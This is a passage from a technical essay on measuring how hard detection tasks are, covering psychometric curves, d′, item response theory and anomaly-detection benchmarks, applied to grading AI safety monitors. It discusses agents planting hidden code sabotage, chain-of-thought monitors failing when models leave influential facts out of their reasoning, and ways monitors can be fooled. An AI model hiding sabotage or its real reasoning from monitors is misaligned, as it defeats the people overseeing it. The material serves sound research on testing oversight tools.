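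The range of defects tested also matters. When the researchers applied the rater to five real models, average legibility ranged from 97% to 99.9% and average coverage from 95% to 99.4%. Any defects in these chains of thought are probably slight, while most of the legibility tests used drastic ones. The tests show that the rater would detect a model that started reasoning in gibberish, but they provide much less evidence about whether a coverage score of 95% is really worse than one of 99%. Emmons and colleagues also warn that models may become unreadable in ways nobody has thought to synthesise, in which case the rater could overestimate how easy they are to monitor.

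### Levels without a dial

Some properties can be ordered but have no obvious parameter to adjust. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) orders tasks by how far they require written reasoning. The idea is that a model can easily leave something out of its chain of thought if it didn't need to write it down. In one task, the model diagnoses thyroid disease from a patient's record, and the monitor has to identify which facts in the record influenced the diagnosis.

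| Level | What the task requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing. The model may be able to give the answer without written reasoning |
| 1 | The model needs written reasoning to reach the answer |
| 2 | The model also needs it to process the fact that the monitor is looking for |
| 3.m | The model has to spend at least *m* consecutive steps mainly on that fact |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels before it, so the levels are ordered by definition. To establish Level 1, the researchers made the model, Qwen3-8B, answer immediately and kept only cases where it gave the target answer with a probability below 1%. They then scored the chains of thought with the capped ratio that Guan and colleagues use. The ratio was close to zero for two facts, the patient's sex and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine". These facts influenced at least 19% and 24% of the correct answers respectively,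 but the model almost never wrote that it had relied on them.

The researchers also used the same two facts to test Level 2. They took reasoning that the model had written without seeing the fact, cut it off where the answer had settled, added the fact to the prompt, and asked for an answer. If the model could use the fact separately from its reasoning, the answer should have shifted about as much as it normally did. It shifted by only about 7% of the normal effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence must have passed through the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention the fact.

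Monitoring therefore failed at Levels 0, 1 and 2. Bürger and colleagues expect it to succeed at Level 3 when *m* is large enough, and they think an earlier Google DeepMind experiment with nearly perfect monitoring was probably at that level. The number *m* is the only part of the scale that works like an adjustable setting, and nobody has yet varied it, so the results can't show where monitoring begins to work. The levels also have no fixed distance between them, and comparing levels usually means comparing different tasks too.

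### The detection curve

With a proper dial, a tester can fit a curve to the detection rates. Psychologists commonly use this form:

P(s) = g + (1 − g − l) F(s)

P(s) is the detection rate at strength s, and F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate g is the share of items the detector flags at zero strength. The lapse rate l is the share it misses however strong the signal is. The curve therefore rises from g to 1 − l. A common choice for F is the Weibull function, F(s) = 1 − exp(−(s/a)^b), where a sets the curve's position and b its steepness.

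The usual explanation for the S shape is that the observer's evidence is noisy, so a small change in signal strength matters most when the decision is close. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (Zhang, 2025) derives the same shape from a different assumption, that telling similar stimuli apart takes effort.

Suppose a tester hides up to 16 lines of sabotage in code changes of equal length. The monitor has a guess rate of 2% and a lapse rate of 6%. F is a Weibull function with b = 2 that reaches one half at four lines.

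| Lines of sabotage | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 4 | 48% |
| 8 | 88% |
| 16 | 94% |

The detection threshold is the strength at which F reaches one half, which is four lines here. At that point the detection rate is halfway between its floor of 2% and its ceiling of 94%. The detection threshold is a test result, measured in lines or degrees, unlike the alarm threshold, which is a score that somebody chooses.

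The guess rate is the monitor's false alarm rate on items at zero strength. A high lapse rate means that the monitor fails on some items for reasons other than subtlety. It may have refused to answer, received only part of a long transcript or misunderstood what counts as sabotage. These faults may be easy to fix, but a tester who saw only the average detection rate could mistake them for poor sensitivity to subtle signals. Monitor B from the earlier example, which caught 72% of strong signals and 68% of weak ones, may have a lapse rate of nearly 30%.

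The slope of the detection curve shows how quickly detection improves around the detection threshold. A steep slope means the monitor has a fairly definite limit. A shallow slope may mean the signal strength setting leaves out something important, so items with the same setting vary a lot in how easy they are to detect.

Testers often fix the lapse rate at zero, which can distort the rest of the curve. In an example from *The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2001), a person chooses which of two displays contains a faint pattern, with 50 trials at each of six pattern strengths. At the highest strength, the person answers the first 49 trials correctly, then blinks on the last one and guesses wrong. If the lapse rate is fixed at zero, this single error cuts the slope of the fitted curve from 1.045 to 0.560, because a steep curve would make an error at that strength almost impossible.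 If the lapse rate is instead estimated from the data, with an upper limit of 6%, the estimate is 1.4% and the slope hardly changes. A single garbled reply from a monitor could distort its fitted curve in the same way.

Estimating the lapse rate requires items with a very strong signal. The documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, warns that researchers often let the lapse rate vary without having collected such data. Misses on the easiest items in a test aren't necessarily lapses, because even those items may be too hard. The tester should include signal strengths at which the detection rate has clearly stopped rising, even though those items seem wasted.

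### How many items each grade needs

Each detection rate on the curve is an estimate from a limited number of items. If a monitor detects 45 of 50 items in a grade, the observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range. For h detections among n items, the 95% interval is

(h + 1.92) / (n + 3.84) ± 1.96 / (n + 3.84) × √(h(n − h)/n + 0.96)

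For 45 of 50, this is 87.1% ± 8.5 points, or about 79% to 96%. If the monitor detects 40 of 50 items in the next grade down, the interval is 67% to 89%. The two intervals overlap considerably, so it is too early to say exactly how much worse the monitor is on the weaker signal. Four times as many items would roughly halve the width of each interval.

The simpler interval in most textbooks assumes that the observed rate follows a normal distribution. It works badly near 0% and 100%, where the ends of a detection curve usually lie. For a monitor that detects all 50 items, it gives a range from 100% to 100%, which wrongly rules out any future misses. The Wilson interval gives 93% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the normal approximation for language model tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and a single grade rarely has that many.

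Fitting a curve helps because it uses all the grades to estimate the detection threshold. It doesn't help if the items aren't independent. Fifty transcripts made from five originals contain less information than the formula assumes, since a monitor that misunderstands one original may miss all ten versions of it.

### Contrast thresholds of multimodal models

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied the whole procedure to models that read images. They generated patterns of visual noise, each limited to a narrow band of spatial frequencies, so its details were all roughly the same size. They set signal strength by varying the contrast across 160 evenly spaced levels from 0 to 0.8. This method is close to ideal because average brightness stayed constant and there was no pattern at zero contrast.

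The models answered yes or no to questions such as "Is there a pattern in the image?" The researchers tried 25 wordings and showed ten images for each combination of wording, frequency and contrast. Ten answers give only a rough estimate for one point on a curve (five yeses out of ten give an interval of 24% to 76%), but each curve is fitted to all 160 contrast levels. The researchers fitted a separate Weibull function for each frequency and wording, because the same contrast can be visible in coarse patterns and invisible in fine ones. The detection threshold was the contrast at which the fitted curve reached 50%, and the model's sensitivity was the inverse of that threshold.

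Human sensitivity peaks at medium frequencies. None of the eight open models compared matched both the shape of the human curve and its absolute values. Qwen2.5-VL-3B came closest in shape, with a correlation of 0.86, but its sensitivities were far from human values. LLaVA-1.5-7B came closest in absolute values, but its correlation was only 0.54.

Question wording made a large difference for some models, especially the InternVL2.5 family. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues treat this as a lack of linguistic robustness, but their fit leaves the cause unclear because it has no guess rate or lapse rate. Wording may affect how well a model detects the pattern, or only how readily it answers yes. In the sabotage example, raising only the guess rate, from 2% to 30%, would move the 50% detection point from about four lines to about three. The monitor would seem more sensitive only because it raised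 more false alarms. The rate of yes answers at zero contrast would help separate the two explanations. It would also help interpret LLaVA's answers, which varied little with wording, because a model that always answers yes would also give the same answers under every wording.

The spacing of the levels also limits the test. The lowest contrast above zero was about 0.005, so the test can measure a poor observer's threshold much more precisely than the threshold of an observer who can see patterns at 0.01. Levels that increased by a constant ratio would have spread the precision more evenly.

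### The d′ measure

Signal detection theory, the psychologists' account of decisions under noise, offers a measure that is meant to be independent of the alarm threshold:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(1%) is about −2.33. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas for several kinds of test.

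The simplest version of signal detection theory assumes that scores for benign items and scores for items with the signal follow normal distributions with the same spread, but that items with the signal have a higher mean. The distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations, is d′. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate but leaves d′ unchanged.

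At a false alarm rate of 1%, a detector with a d′ of 2 has z(detection rate) = 2 − 2.33 = −0.33, so its detection rate is 37%. The AUC is the share of the standard normal curve below d′/√2.

| d′ | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.998 |

An AUC of 0.92 sounds excellent, but this detector misses nearly two thirds of the signals. Between a d′ of 3 and a d′ of 4, the AUC barely moves while the share of missed signals falls from 25% to 5%. (How to choose the false alarm rate is a question for the section on benign items.)

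The measure d′ also helps compare GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 at finding defects in agent tests. GPT-5.4 had a 70% detection rate and a 16% false-alarm rate, which give a d′ of 1.52. Sonnet 4.6 had rates of 42% and 5%, which give a d′ of 1.44. If the equal-spread assumption holds, the two models are about equally good at identifying the defect and differ mainly in how readily they report it.

The theory also explains how the two kinds of threshold are related. Suppose a temperature detector's d′ rises by 1 for each degree of deviation. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it catches half of the deviations of 2.33 degrees. If its user lowers the alarm threshold until the false alarm rate is 10%, it catches half of the deviations of 1.28 degrees, even though the detector is no better. A detection threshold is therefore meaningful only together with the false alarm rate at which the tester measured it.

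Perfect results give an infinite d′ because z(100%) is infinite. One common remedy adds half an item to each of the four outcomes, so that 50 detections out of 50 count as 50.5 out of 51. The highest possible d′ then depends on the number of items. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether language models can recognise AI-written text, calculates d′ from the AUC and has a similar limit. A model that puts every pair of texts in the right order gets 3.64 if there are 100 pairs and 4.54 if there are 748. On an easy grade, such a difference in d′ may reflect only the size of the test.

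Small samples also make d′ uncertain in the middle of its range. If the false alarm rate is known to be exactly 1%, detecting 45 of 50 items gives a d′ of 3.6, but the Wilson interval for the detection rate corresponds to d′ values from 3.1 to 4.0. Uncertainty in the false alarm rate widens that range further.

### When the spreads are unequal

The equal-spread assumption often fails. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested it on three small language models: base Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B and instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's word choice is), for 168,000 trials in total. A correct answer counted as the signal, and the score was the average log-probability the model had assigned to the words of its answer. The study therefore measured how well models'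 confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, which is a different task from monitoring another system.

Plotting z(detection rate) against z(false alarm rate) for every alarm threshold shows how the spreads compare. If both distributions are normal, the points form a straight line whose slope is the spread of the benign scores divided by the spread of the signal scores. Equal spreads give a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. The slopes were as low as 0.52 in the instruction-tuned models and around 0.8, a typical value for human recognition memory, in the base model. The scores of correct answers were therefore more spread out than those of wrong ones, presumably because models learn some facts thoroughly and others barely.

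The scores of items with misbehaviour could easily be more spread out too, since some cases are blatant and others subtle. Mixing grades is enough to cause this. If three equal-sized grades have d′ values of 1, 2 and 3, and the scores within each grade have the same spread as the benign scores, the combined scores have about 1.3 times that spread, so the ratio of benign to misbehaviour spread is 0.77. Calculating d′ separately for each grade removes this source of error, but not error from differences among items within a grade.

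Unequal spreads matter most at low false alarm rates. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 catches 37% of signals if the slope is 1, 60% if it is 0.6, and 17% if it is 1.5. A tester who needs the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate should therefore measure it directly instead of calculating it from the AUC or from results at a higher false alarm rate.

A version of d′ called d_a allows for unequal spreads but still assumes normal distributions. On one set of questions, at a temperature of 1, Mistral had a d_a of 1.97 and the instruction-tuned Llama 1.39. Cacioli concludes from this that Mistral separates right from wrong answers better. But the AUC, which doesn't assume any shape for the distributions, ranks them the other way, with 0.71 for Mistral and 0.77 for Llama. If the distributions were normal, a d_a of 1.97 would correspond to an AUC of about 0.92, so the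 normal model doesn't fit Mistral's scores. Cacioli notes that the estimate depends on how the analysis groups the scores and prefers a value between 1.45 and 1.59 for Mistral, but even this would imply an AUC of around 0.85.

The study also shows how hard it is to change a language model's alarm threshold without changing anything else. The AUC rose with temperature for every model, although Cacioli had predicted that only the threshold would move. For the base version of Llama, the AUC went from 0.75 to 0.86, while the share of correct answers fell from 59% to 34%. Temperature changes the answers themselves, so the models were no longer judging the same items. Prompts that told the models to be cautious led the two instruction-tuned models to refuse 8% to 11% of questions and lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25. A company that rewords its monitor's prompt to reduce false alarms may likewise make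 the monitor worse at distinguishing misbehaviour from normal behaviour.

These results weaken the comparison between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. If the spreads are equal, raising GPT-5.4's alarm threshold until its false alarm rate matches Sonnet's 5% would lower its detection rate from 70% to about 45%, barely above Sonnet's 42%. If the slope is 0.6, the detection rate would fall only to about 55%, and GPT-5.4 would be clearly better. One pair of rates per model isn't enough to determine the slope, so the tester would need scores from both models, or at least results at several alarm thresholds.

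## Estimating difficulty when it cannot be set directly

A tester cannot set the strength of a fault that has already happened, and many planted signals have no unit of strength. Sabotage, for example, may be subtle because the code is obscure, because the agent gives a plausible excuse, or because the damage looks like an ordinary bug. In these cases, the tester has to estimate which items are hard. They can train a model on the correct labels and measure how clearly it separates each item from the other class, run a panel of detectors and record which items they miss, or ask experts to rank the kinds of case by difficulty.

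### An oracle trained with the labels

Most anomaly detectors have to find the anomalies in a mixture of normal and anomalous points without any labels. A tester who has the labels can use them to train a model, called an oracle, on the same data. If even the oracle can hardly tell an anomaly from the normal points, that anomaly is probably hard for other detectors too.

Emmott and colleagues began the systematic grading of anomaly detection benchmarks when they introduced this method in 2013. They extended it in 2015 and later added control groups and significance tests. They started with 19 public datasets on subjects such as spam, wine, faulty steel plates and handwritten digits. Each had at least 1,000 rows and at most 200 numerical features, which they rescaled to a mean of zero and a variance of one.

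They then divided every dataset into candidate normal points and candidate anomalies. If a dataset had two classes, the smaller class supplied the anomalies. If it recorded a quantity, such as the strength of concrete, they split it at the median. If it had many classes, they trained a classifier to find which classes were easily confused and tried to split those between the normal and anomalous groups. In each case, they wanted the anomalies to come from a different real process than the normal points, because the extreme values of a single process are unusual but not anomalous.

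The oracle was a kernel logistic regression. This model compares a point with labelled examples, adds up the similarities using weights learned from the labels, and converts the total s into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−s)). Point difficulty is the probability the oracle gives to the wrong class. Suppose a spam email has a total of 1.5 in favour of spam. The oracle gives spam a probability of 82%, so the point difficulty is 0.18. If the total is −0.4, the probability of spam is 40% and the point difficulty is 0.60, so the oracle would misclassify the email.

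Emmott and colleagues built each benchmark by drawing points one at a time and rejecting any that would break the chosen settings. They controlled four properties:

| Property | Measure | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Point difficulty | Mean probability of the wrong class | Under 1/6, 1/6 to 1/3, 1/3 to 1/2, over 1/2 |
| Relative frequency | Share of anomalies | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% |
| Clusteredness | log(variance of normal points / variance of anomalies) | Below 0, above 0 |
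| Irrelevant features | Factor a by which the average distance between points grows | 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 |

Each of the first three properties also had a control setting, in which the researchers left it alone.

The Spambase dataset, for example, has 4,207 emails with 57 features in the version listed in *Bagged Regularized k-Distances for Anomaly Detection* (2023). The 1,679 spam emails are the smaller class, so they serve as the anomalies. A benchmark may use at most 90% of the candidate normal points, or 2,275 of the 2,528 legitimate emails. The tester then adds 23 spam emails to reach a relative frequency of 1%. If these have a quarter of the variance of the legitimate emails, clusteredness is log 4, or about 1.4, and the benchmark counts as clustered. A negative value would mean that the spam was more scattered than the legitimate email.

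To add an irrelevant feature, the tester picks an existing feature and gives every email a value drawn at random from that feature's values. The new feature looks realistic but contains no information about which emails are spam. The squared distance between two points is a sum with one term per feature, so the distance grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. Increasing the average distance by a factor of a therefore takes a total of about a²d features, where d is the original number. To double the distances in Spambase, the tester needs 4 × 57 = 228 features, of which 171 are irrelevant.

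The difficulty grade is the mean over all the points in the benchmark, including the normal ones, so it can be low even when the anomalies are hard, if they are rare. Suppose the legitimate emails have a mean difficulty of 0.05 and the 23 spam emails have a mean of 0.70. The overall mean is 0.057, which puts the benchmark in the easiest grade even though the spam is very hard for the oracle to recognise. To measure how hard the anomalies are, a tester should average over them alone.

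### Results on 25,685 benchmarks

The settings allow 360 combinations, and Emmott and colleagues aimed for five benchmarks per combination from each dataset. Some datasets had too few suitable points, so the 19 datasets produced 25,685 benchmarks instead of the possible 34,200. The researchers ran eight detectors on every benchmark, without labels.

They first checked which results were better than chance. For every combination of normal and anomalous points, they generated a million random rankings and calculated the AUC of each. A detector passed if its AUC was higher than 99.9% of these. A benchmark failed if none of the eight detectors passed, and 41% of the benchmarks failed.

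| Mean point difficulty | Benchmarks on which no detector beat chance |
|---|---|
| Under 1/6 | 28% |
| 1/6 to 1/3 | 43% |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 57% |
| Over 1/2 | 75% |

The steady rise is good evidence that the oracle's grades track difficulty for detectors that never saw the labels. The 28% at the easiest grade is harder to interpret, because a benchmark can also fail because it has too few anomalies. With 2,275 legitimate emails, a detector needs an AUC of about 0.56 to pass if there are 253 spam emails, about 0.69 if there are 23, and about 0.98 if there are two. This probably explains much of why 73% of benchmarks failed when the relative frequency of anomalies was 0.1%, but only 25% failed when it was 10%.

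The failure rate also depended heavily on the source of the data. It was 97% for benchmarks built from a dataset on where proteins are located in yeast cells, but under 5% for those built from a dataset on the layout of printed pages. Emmott and colleagues advise against using the yeast data at all, and against using benchmarks in the hardest grade, which consist largely of points that even the oracle has trouble classifying.

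After discarding the failed benchmarks, they fitted a statistical model to see what determined a detector's AUC. The full model explained 50% of the variation. Removing the source dataset from the model lowered that by 24 percentage points, removing the four controlled properties lowered it by 18, and removing the choice of detector lowered it by only 5. Point difficulty alone accounted for less than 3 points. That figure may understate its importance, since discarding failed benchmarks removed three quarters of those in the hardest grade and the grades provide little information about rare anomalies.

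The best detector changed with the settings. The table gives average AUCs for three of the eight detectors, converted back from the logarithmic scale the researchers used for averaging. Isolation forest splits the data at random and flags points that end up alone after few splits. Robust density estimation flags points in sparse regions. The angle-based method flags points whose neighbours all lie in similar directions.

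| Benchmarks | Isolation forest | Robust density estimation | Angle-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that passed | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| No irrelevant features | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Many irrelevant features | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Strongly clustered anomalies | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Isolation forest won overall, but it would not have won without the benchmarks that had irrelevant features. A tester could also easily choose the winner by selecting which datasets to include. With only four of the 19 source datasets, robust density estimation came first by AUC, and the detector LODA came first by average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

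To check whether some benchmarks were too easy to be informative, Emmott and colleagues ran a trivial detector that scores each point by its distance from the mean of the data. On average, isolation forest's AUC was about 11% higher than the trivial detector's, and those of five other detectors were 6% to 8% higher. The remaining two detectors, both based on support vector machines, did worse than the trivial detector, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of choosing good settings for them. A high score on an easy grade may therefore mean only that the anomalies are far from the mean.

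### Where the oracle misleads

An oracle is given the locations of the anomalies, so it can rate a point as easy even if the point looks normal to a detector without labels. Suppose 95% of points follow a standard normal distribution and the other 5% are anomalies clustered around 3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. At exactly 3, anomalies outnumber normal points by almost 50 to 1, so an ideal oracle gives a point difficulty of about 0.02. But the cluster makes the region around 3 dense, so a detector that scores points by sparsity ranks about a quarter of the normal points as more suspicious than an anomaly at 3. Emmott and colleagues therefore measure clusteredness separately, since a difficulty grade would be hard to interpret without it.

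*Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (2020) describes a way to separate the two problems. When testers generate the data from known distributions, they can calculate an ideal detector instead of training one. One ideal score uses the distributions of both normal points and outliers, like Emmott's oracle. Another uses only the overall density of the data, which is closer to what a detector without labels could learn. In the example above, the first score would be excellent and the second poor. The gap between them shows how much of the difficulty comes from the lack of labels.

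*Homophily Outlier Detection in Non-IID Categorical Data* (2021) uses a simpler measure of difficulty based on labels, the share of features that are noisy. It scores how well each feature alone ranks outliers above normal objects, and counts the feature as noise if its AUC is below 0.5. This share is easy to calculate and explain, but it misses anomalies that are visible only in a combination of features, such as a high temperature while a heater is off.

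An oracle also can't distinguish a hard item from a wrong label. If it gives a point labelled as an anomaly a 95% probability of being normal, the point may be an extremely well-hidden anomaly or a mislabelled normal point. Splitting a quantity at its median to create two classes makes this problem worse, because two batches of concrete with almost equal strength can fall on opposite sides. Emmott and colleagues expected such points to be hard, and 52% of the benchmarks made this way failed, compared with 25% of those from datasets that already had two classes. The difficulty of finding an average batch of concrete may not be a good guide to the difficulty of finding a real fault.

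Difficulty estimates also depend on the oracle, because a weak one makes every point look hard and a flexible one can memorise the labels and make every point look easy. A tester can avoid the memorisation problem by grading each point with a model trained only on other points.

Models trained on labels can also simulate human analysts. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, used Emmott's benchmarks to test explanations of why a point is anomalous. They trained a simulated analyst on the labels and revealed a point's features one by one until the analyst recognised the anomaly. The number of features needed indicates how much work it takes to confirm an anomaly, which is a useful measure of difficulty when a person has to review every alarm. This number also depends on the explanation, since a poor one reveals the decisive feature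 late.

For transcripts of AI agents, the nearest equivalent of an oracle is a judge model that is given the agent's secret instructions, like the one Guan and colleagues used to label sabotage. If this judge finds no evidence in the transcript, a monitor without those instructions is unlikely to find any. The judge's confidence could serve as a difficulty grade, although having the instructions may lead the judge to label harmless actions as sabotage.

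### What later benchmarks kept

Later collections of anomaly detection datasets have mostly kept the relabelling of existing data but dropped the difficulty grades. Campos and colleagues made about 1,000 variants of 23 datasets, according to *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025). They varied the share of outliers, the scaling of the features and the presence of duplicates, and drew ten random samples for each share of outliers because the choice of outliers might affect the results. *LOSDD* (2022) reports that they also objected to careless relabelling, pointing out that some commonly used datasets may not contain meaningful outliers. For example, removing most of the Rs from a dataset of letters makes the remaining Rs rare, but not necessarily abnormal.

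In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested 30 detectors on 57 datasets. They included irrelevant features, up to half of the total, and generated four kinds of anomaly: clustered ones, local ones that deviate from nearby points, global ones that deviate from the data as a whole, and ones that break the usual relationships between features. A number controls how far the clustered, local and global anomalies deviate, but the researchers fixed it at a single value for each kind, such as five for local anomalies. Varying it would have produced a detection curve for each of these three kinds.

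*ADBench* has no grade for point difficulty, and its main comparison found no unsupervised detector statistically better than the others. *LOSDD* describes this result as typical of using as many datasets as possible without selecting among them. Emmott's results suggest this happens because detectors' advantages can cancel out in an average over a mixed collection, for example if one detector is better with irrelevant features and another with clustered anomalies.

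In *MacrOData*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) criticise the range of difficulty in *ADBench*. Most detectors have an AUC above 0.9 on some of its datasets and are often close to chance on others, including the yeast data. They also argue that the outliers in *ADBench* are mainly global, which favours simple distance-based methods. Their collection is much larger, with 1,646 real and 800 synthetic datasets.

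For the real datasets, an oracle is used only as a filter. A dataset is excluded unless a random forest trained with the labels reaches an AUC of at least 0.6. This removes datasets in which the labels have little to do with the features, but also any real anomalies that are too subtle for a random forest to detect. In the synthetic datasets, severity can be set directly, for example by changing the number of features affected or the amount by which their variance grows.

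Isolation forest, Emmott's overall winner, had the worst average rank of the classical methods in this collection, at 9.6 out of 14. An ensemble of Gaussian mixtures, another density-based method, had the best at 4.9, though it was slightly behind isolation forest in Emmott's study. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Ding and colleagues trained the detectors on normal points only, while Emmott's detectors learned from data that contained anomalies. Density-based methods may benefit more than others from clean training data. The change is another example of how much a ranking depends on how the benchmark is built.

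### Item response theory

A tester can grade items without an oracle by running a panel of many detectors on them and using the results. *No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper* (2019) does this for whole datasets of streaming data with a panel of 20 anomaly detectors. It bases a dataset's difficulty on the detectors' average score and defines its diversity as the standard deviation of their scores. High diversity means the detectors disagree, which makes the dataset useful for telling them apart. Both figures depend on the metric, so a dataset can look hard by one metric and easier by another.

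Simple averages are misleading when different detectors have attempted different items, because an item may look easy only because strong detectors attempted it. Item response theory, which psychologists use for exams, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test takers together. In a common version, the probability that a detector gets an item right is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

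Here t is the detector's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. A detector whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The discrimination a determines how quickly the chance rises with ability. For an item with a difficulty of 1:

| Detector's ability | P if a = 2 | P if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% |

The item with a discrimination of 2 separates strong detectors from weak ones much better. The formula has the same S shape as the detection curve, but it describes one item across different detectors rather than one detector across different signal strengths.

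Two items can be about equally hard even if their detection rates are far apart, when the monitors that attempted them differ in ability. Suppose ten strong monitors, with an ability of 1.5, attempt one item and eight catch it, while ten average monitors, with an ability of 0, attempt another and five catch it. The detection rates are 80% and 50%. If a is 1 for both items, the estimated difficulty is 1.5 − ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.11 for the first and 0 for the second.

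Real collections of results often have many gaps. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD* page gives results for 24 language models on 191,727 questions about whether a model understands its own situation. These are ordinary models rather than detectors, but the table has the form that item response theory needs, with one row per model and one column per item. Only 11% of its cells contain a result, or fewer than three models per item on average. Several of the sample questions have a solve rate of 0%. With so few attempts, this could mean that the questions are very hard or that only weak models tried them. The formula alone can't give such an item a finite difficulty, so the tester must also assume which values are plausible.

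A panel of monitors is usually too small to grade items precisely. Even if the abilities of 20 monitors are known and all lie close to an item's difficulty, the 95% interval for that difficulty is about ±0.9 when a is 1. The item in the table could then be anywhere from slightly harder than average to very hard. Narrowing the interval to ±0.2 would take nearly 400 monitors, and several versions of the same model would not count as independent members. Testers can get more reliable grades by estimating the difficulty of groups of similar items instead of single items.

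If the tester counts only items with the signal, a monitor that flags everything will appear to have the highest ability. To prevent this, the tester can set every monitor's alarm threshold to give the same false alarm rate before recording hits and misses. Refusals and garbled answers can also distort the estimated difficulty, as can rapid guessing, cheating and other unusual behaviour in exams. *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (2025) describes methods for handling such behaviour in exams.

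A discrimination below zero means weaker test takers do better on the item than stronger ones. Exam writers usually revise or remove such an item. *Comprehensive Algorithm Portfolio Evaluation using Item Response Theory* (2023) interprets this differently for algorithms, because an algorithm that is poor on average may be the best one for an unusual kind of problem. In a benchmark for monitors, the tester should check the label first. If a transcript labelled as sabotage contains none, good monitors will correctly not flag it, while poor ones may.

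Researchers have applied item response theory to anomaly detectors, but not always to grade items. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Ensembles using Item Response Theory* (2021) uses it to combine several detectors into one.

### The circularity of panel grades

An item's estimated difficulty depends on which monitors are in the panel. Suppose nine monitors read only an agent's actions and a tenth also reads its chain of thought. In one transcript the sabotage is obvious from the actions, but the reasoning doesn't mention it. In another the actions look innocent, but the agent explains its plan in its reasoning. The nine monitors catch only the first case, so the panel grades it as easy and the second as hard. If the nine concentrated on the reasoning instead, the order could easily be reversed. The usual form of item response theory can't represent this, because it gives each detector a single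 ability and each item a single difficulty.

The benchmark ImageNet-O is an extreme case, because its panel had a single member. It tests whether image classifiers can recognise that a picture belongs to a class they were never trained on, which a classifier can do by raising an alarm when its confidence is low. The pictures were chosen because one classifier, ResNet-50, failed to recognise them as unfamiliar. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) reports results for 525 classifiers on ImageNet-O. ResNet-50 did worst, and many of the others did quite well.

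Galil and colleagues avoid this bias by measuring difficulty separately for each classifier. They took a large set of classes that were not among the classifiers' training classes and removed those that overlapped with them, such as "bear" when the training classes included "brown bear". For each remaining class, they used 150 pictures to measure the classifier's average confidence and kept another 50 for the test. The more confident the classifier is about an unfamiliar class, the harder it is for it to detect that the class is unfamiliar. They sorted the classes by confidence and selected groups of 1,000 at 11 levels of difficulty, from the easiest to the hardest.

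Using separate pictures for grading and testing guards against luck, as does OpenAI's split of its runs into two groups. Suppose a monitor has a 50% chance of catching each of 200 items. It will miss about 100 in one run. If the tester labels those items hard and measures the monitor's detection rate on them from the same run, the rate will be zero. In a new run it would be about 50%.

Self-grading removes the influence of other detectors, but it gives every detector a different test. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for the same problem, objects that this makes comparisons ambiguous and that grading tens of thousands of classes for every detector takes a great deal of computing. Galil and colleagues had argued that it is fairer to test a fish and a monkey each on what it finds hardest. They also argued that two classifiers can be compared at the hardest level. If A does better on its own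 hardest classes than B does on B's, then A must also do better than B on B's hardest classes, because A does at least as well on those as on its own hardest classes.

The argument works only for the hardest level and, in reverse, for the easiest, so it provides no comparison at the nine levels in between. It is also only approximately correct, because the researchers define the hardest classes by average confidence but measure performance by AUC. AUC depends on the whole distribution of confidence, so a group with a higher average doesn't always have a lower AUC.

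Their results show that difficulty depends heavily on the detector. Most classes appeared at each of the 11 levels for at least one of the 525 classifiers. A few classes were at the hardest level for almost all the classifiers. One was the viceroy butterfly, which looks very similar to the monarch, a class the classifiers had learned. Every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. An expert can tell the two apart by a black line across the hindwing. An item can therefore be extremely hard for almost every classifier in a large panel but easy for a detector that uses the right feature.

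The classifiers ranked in nearly the same order at neighbouring levels, with a correlation of 0.99 between the fifth and sixth. Galil and colleagues conclude that testing a few levels is usually enough to choose a model. But the correlation between the easiest and hardest levels was only 0.38, so a user who needs to detect the hardest cases can't rely on results from the easy ones. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, scored higher on average across the levels than 96% of the other classifiers but was below the median at the hardest level. The researchers suspect that it confuses classes whose names share a word, such as "viceroy butterfly" and "monarch butterfly".

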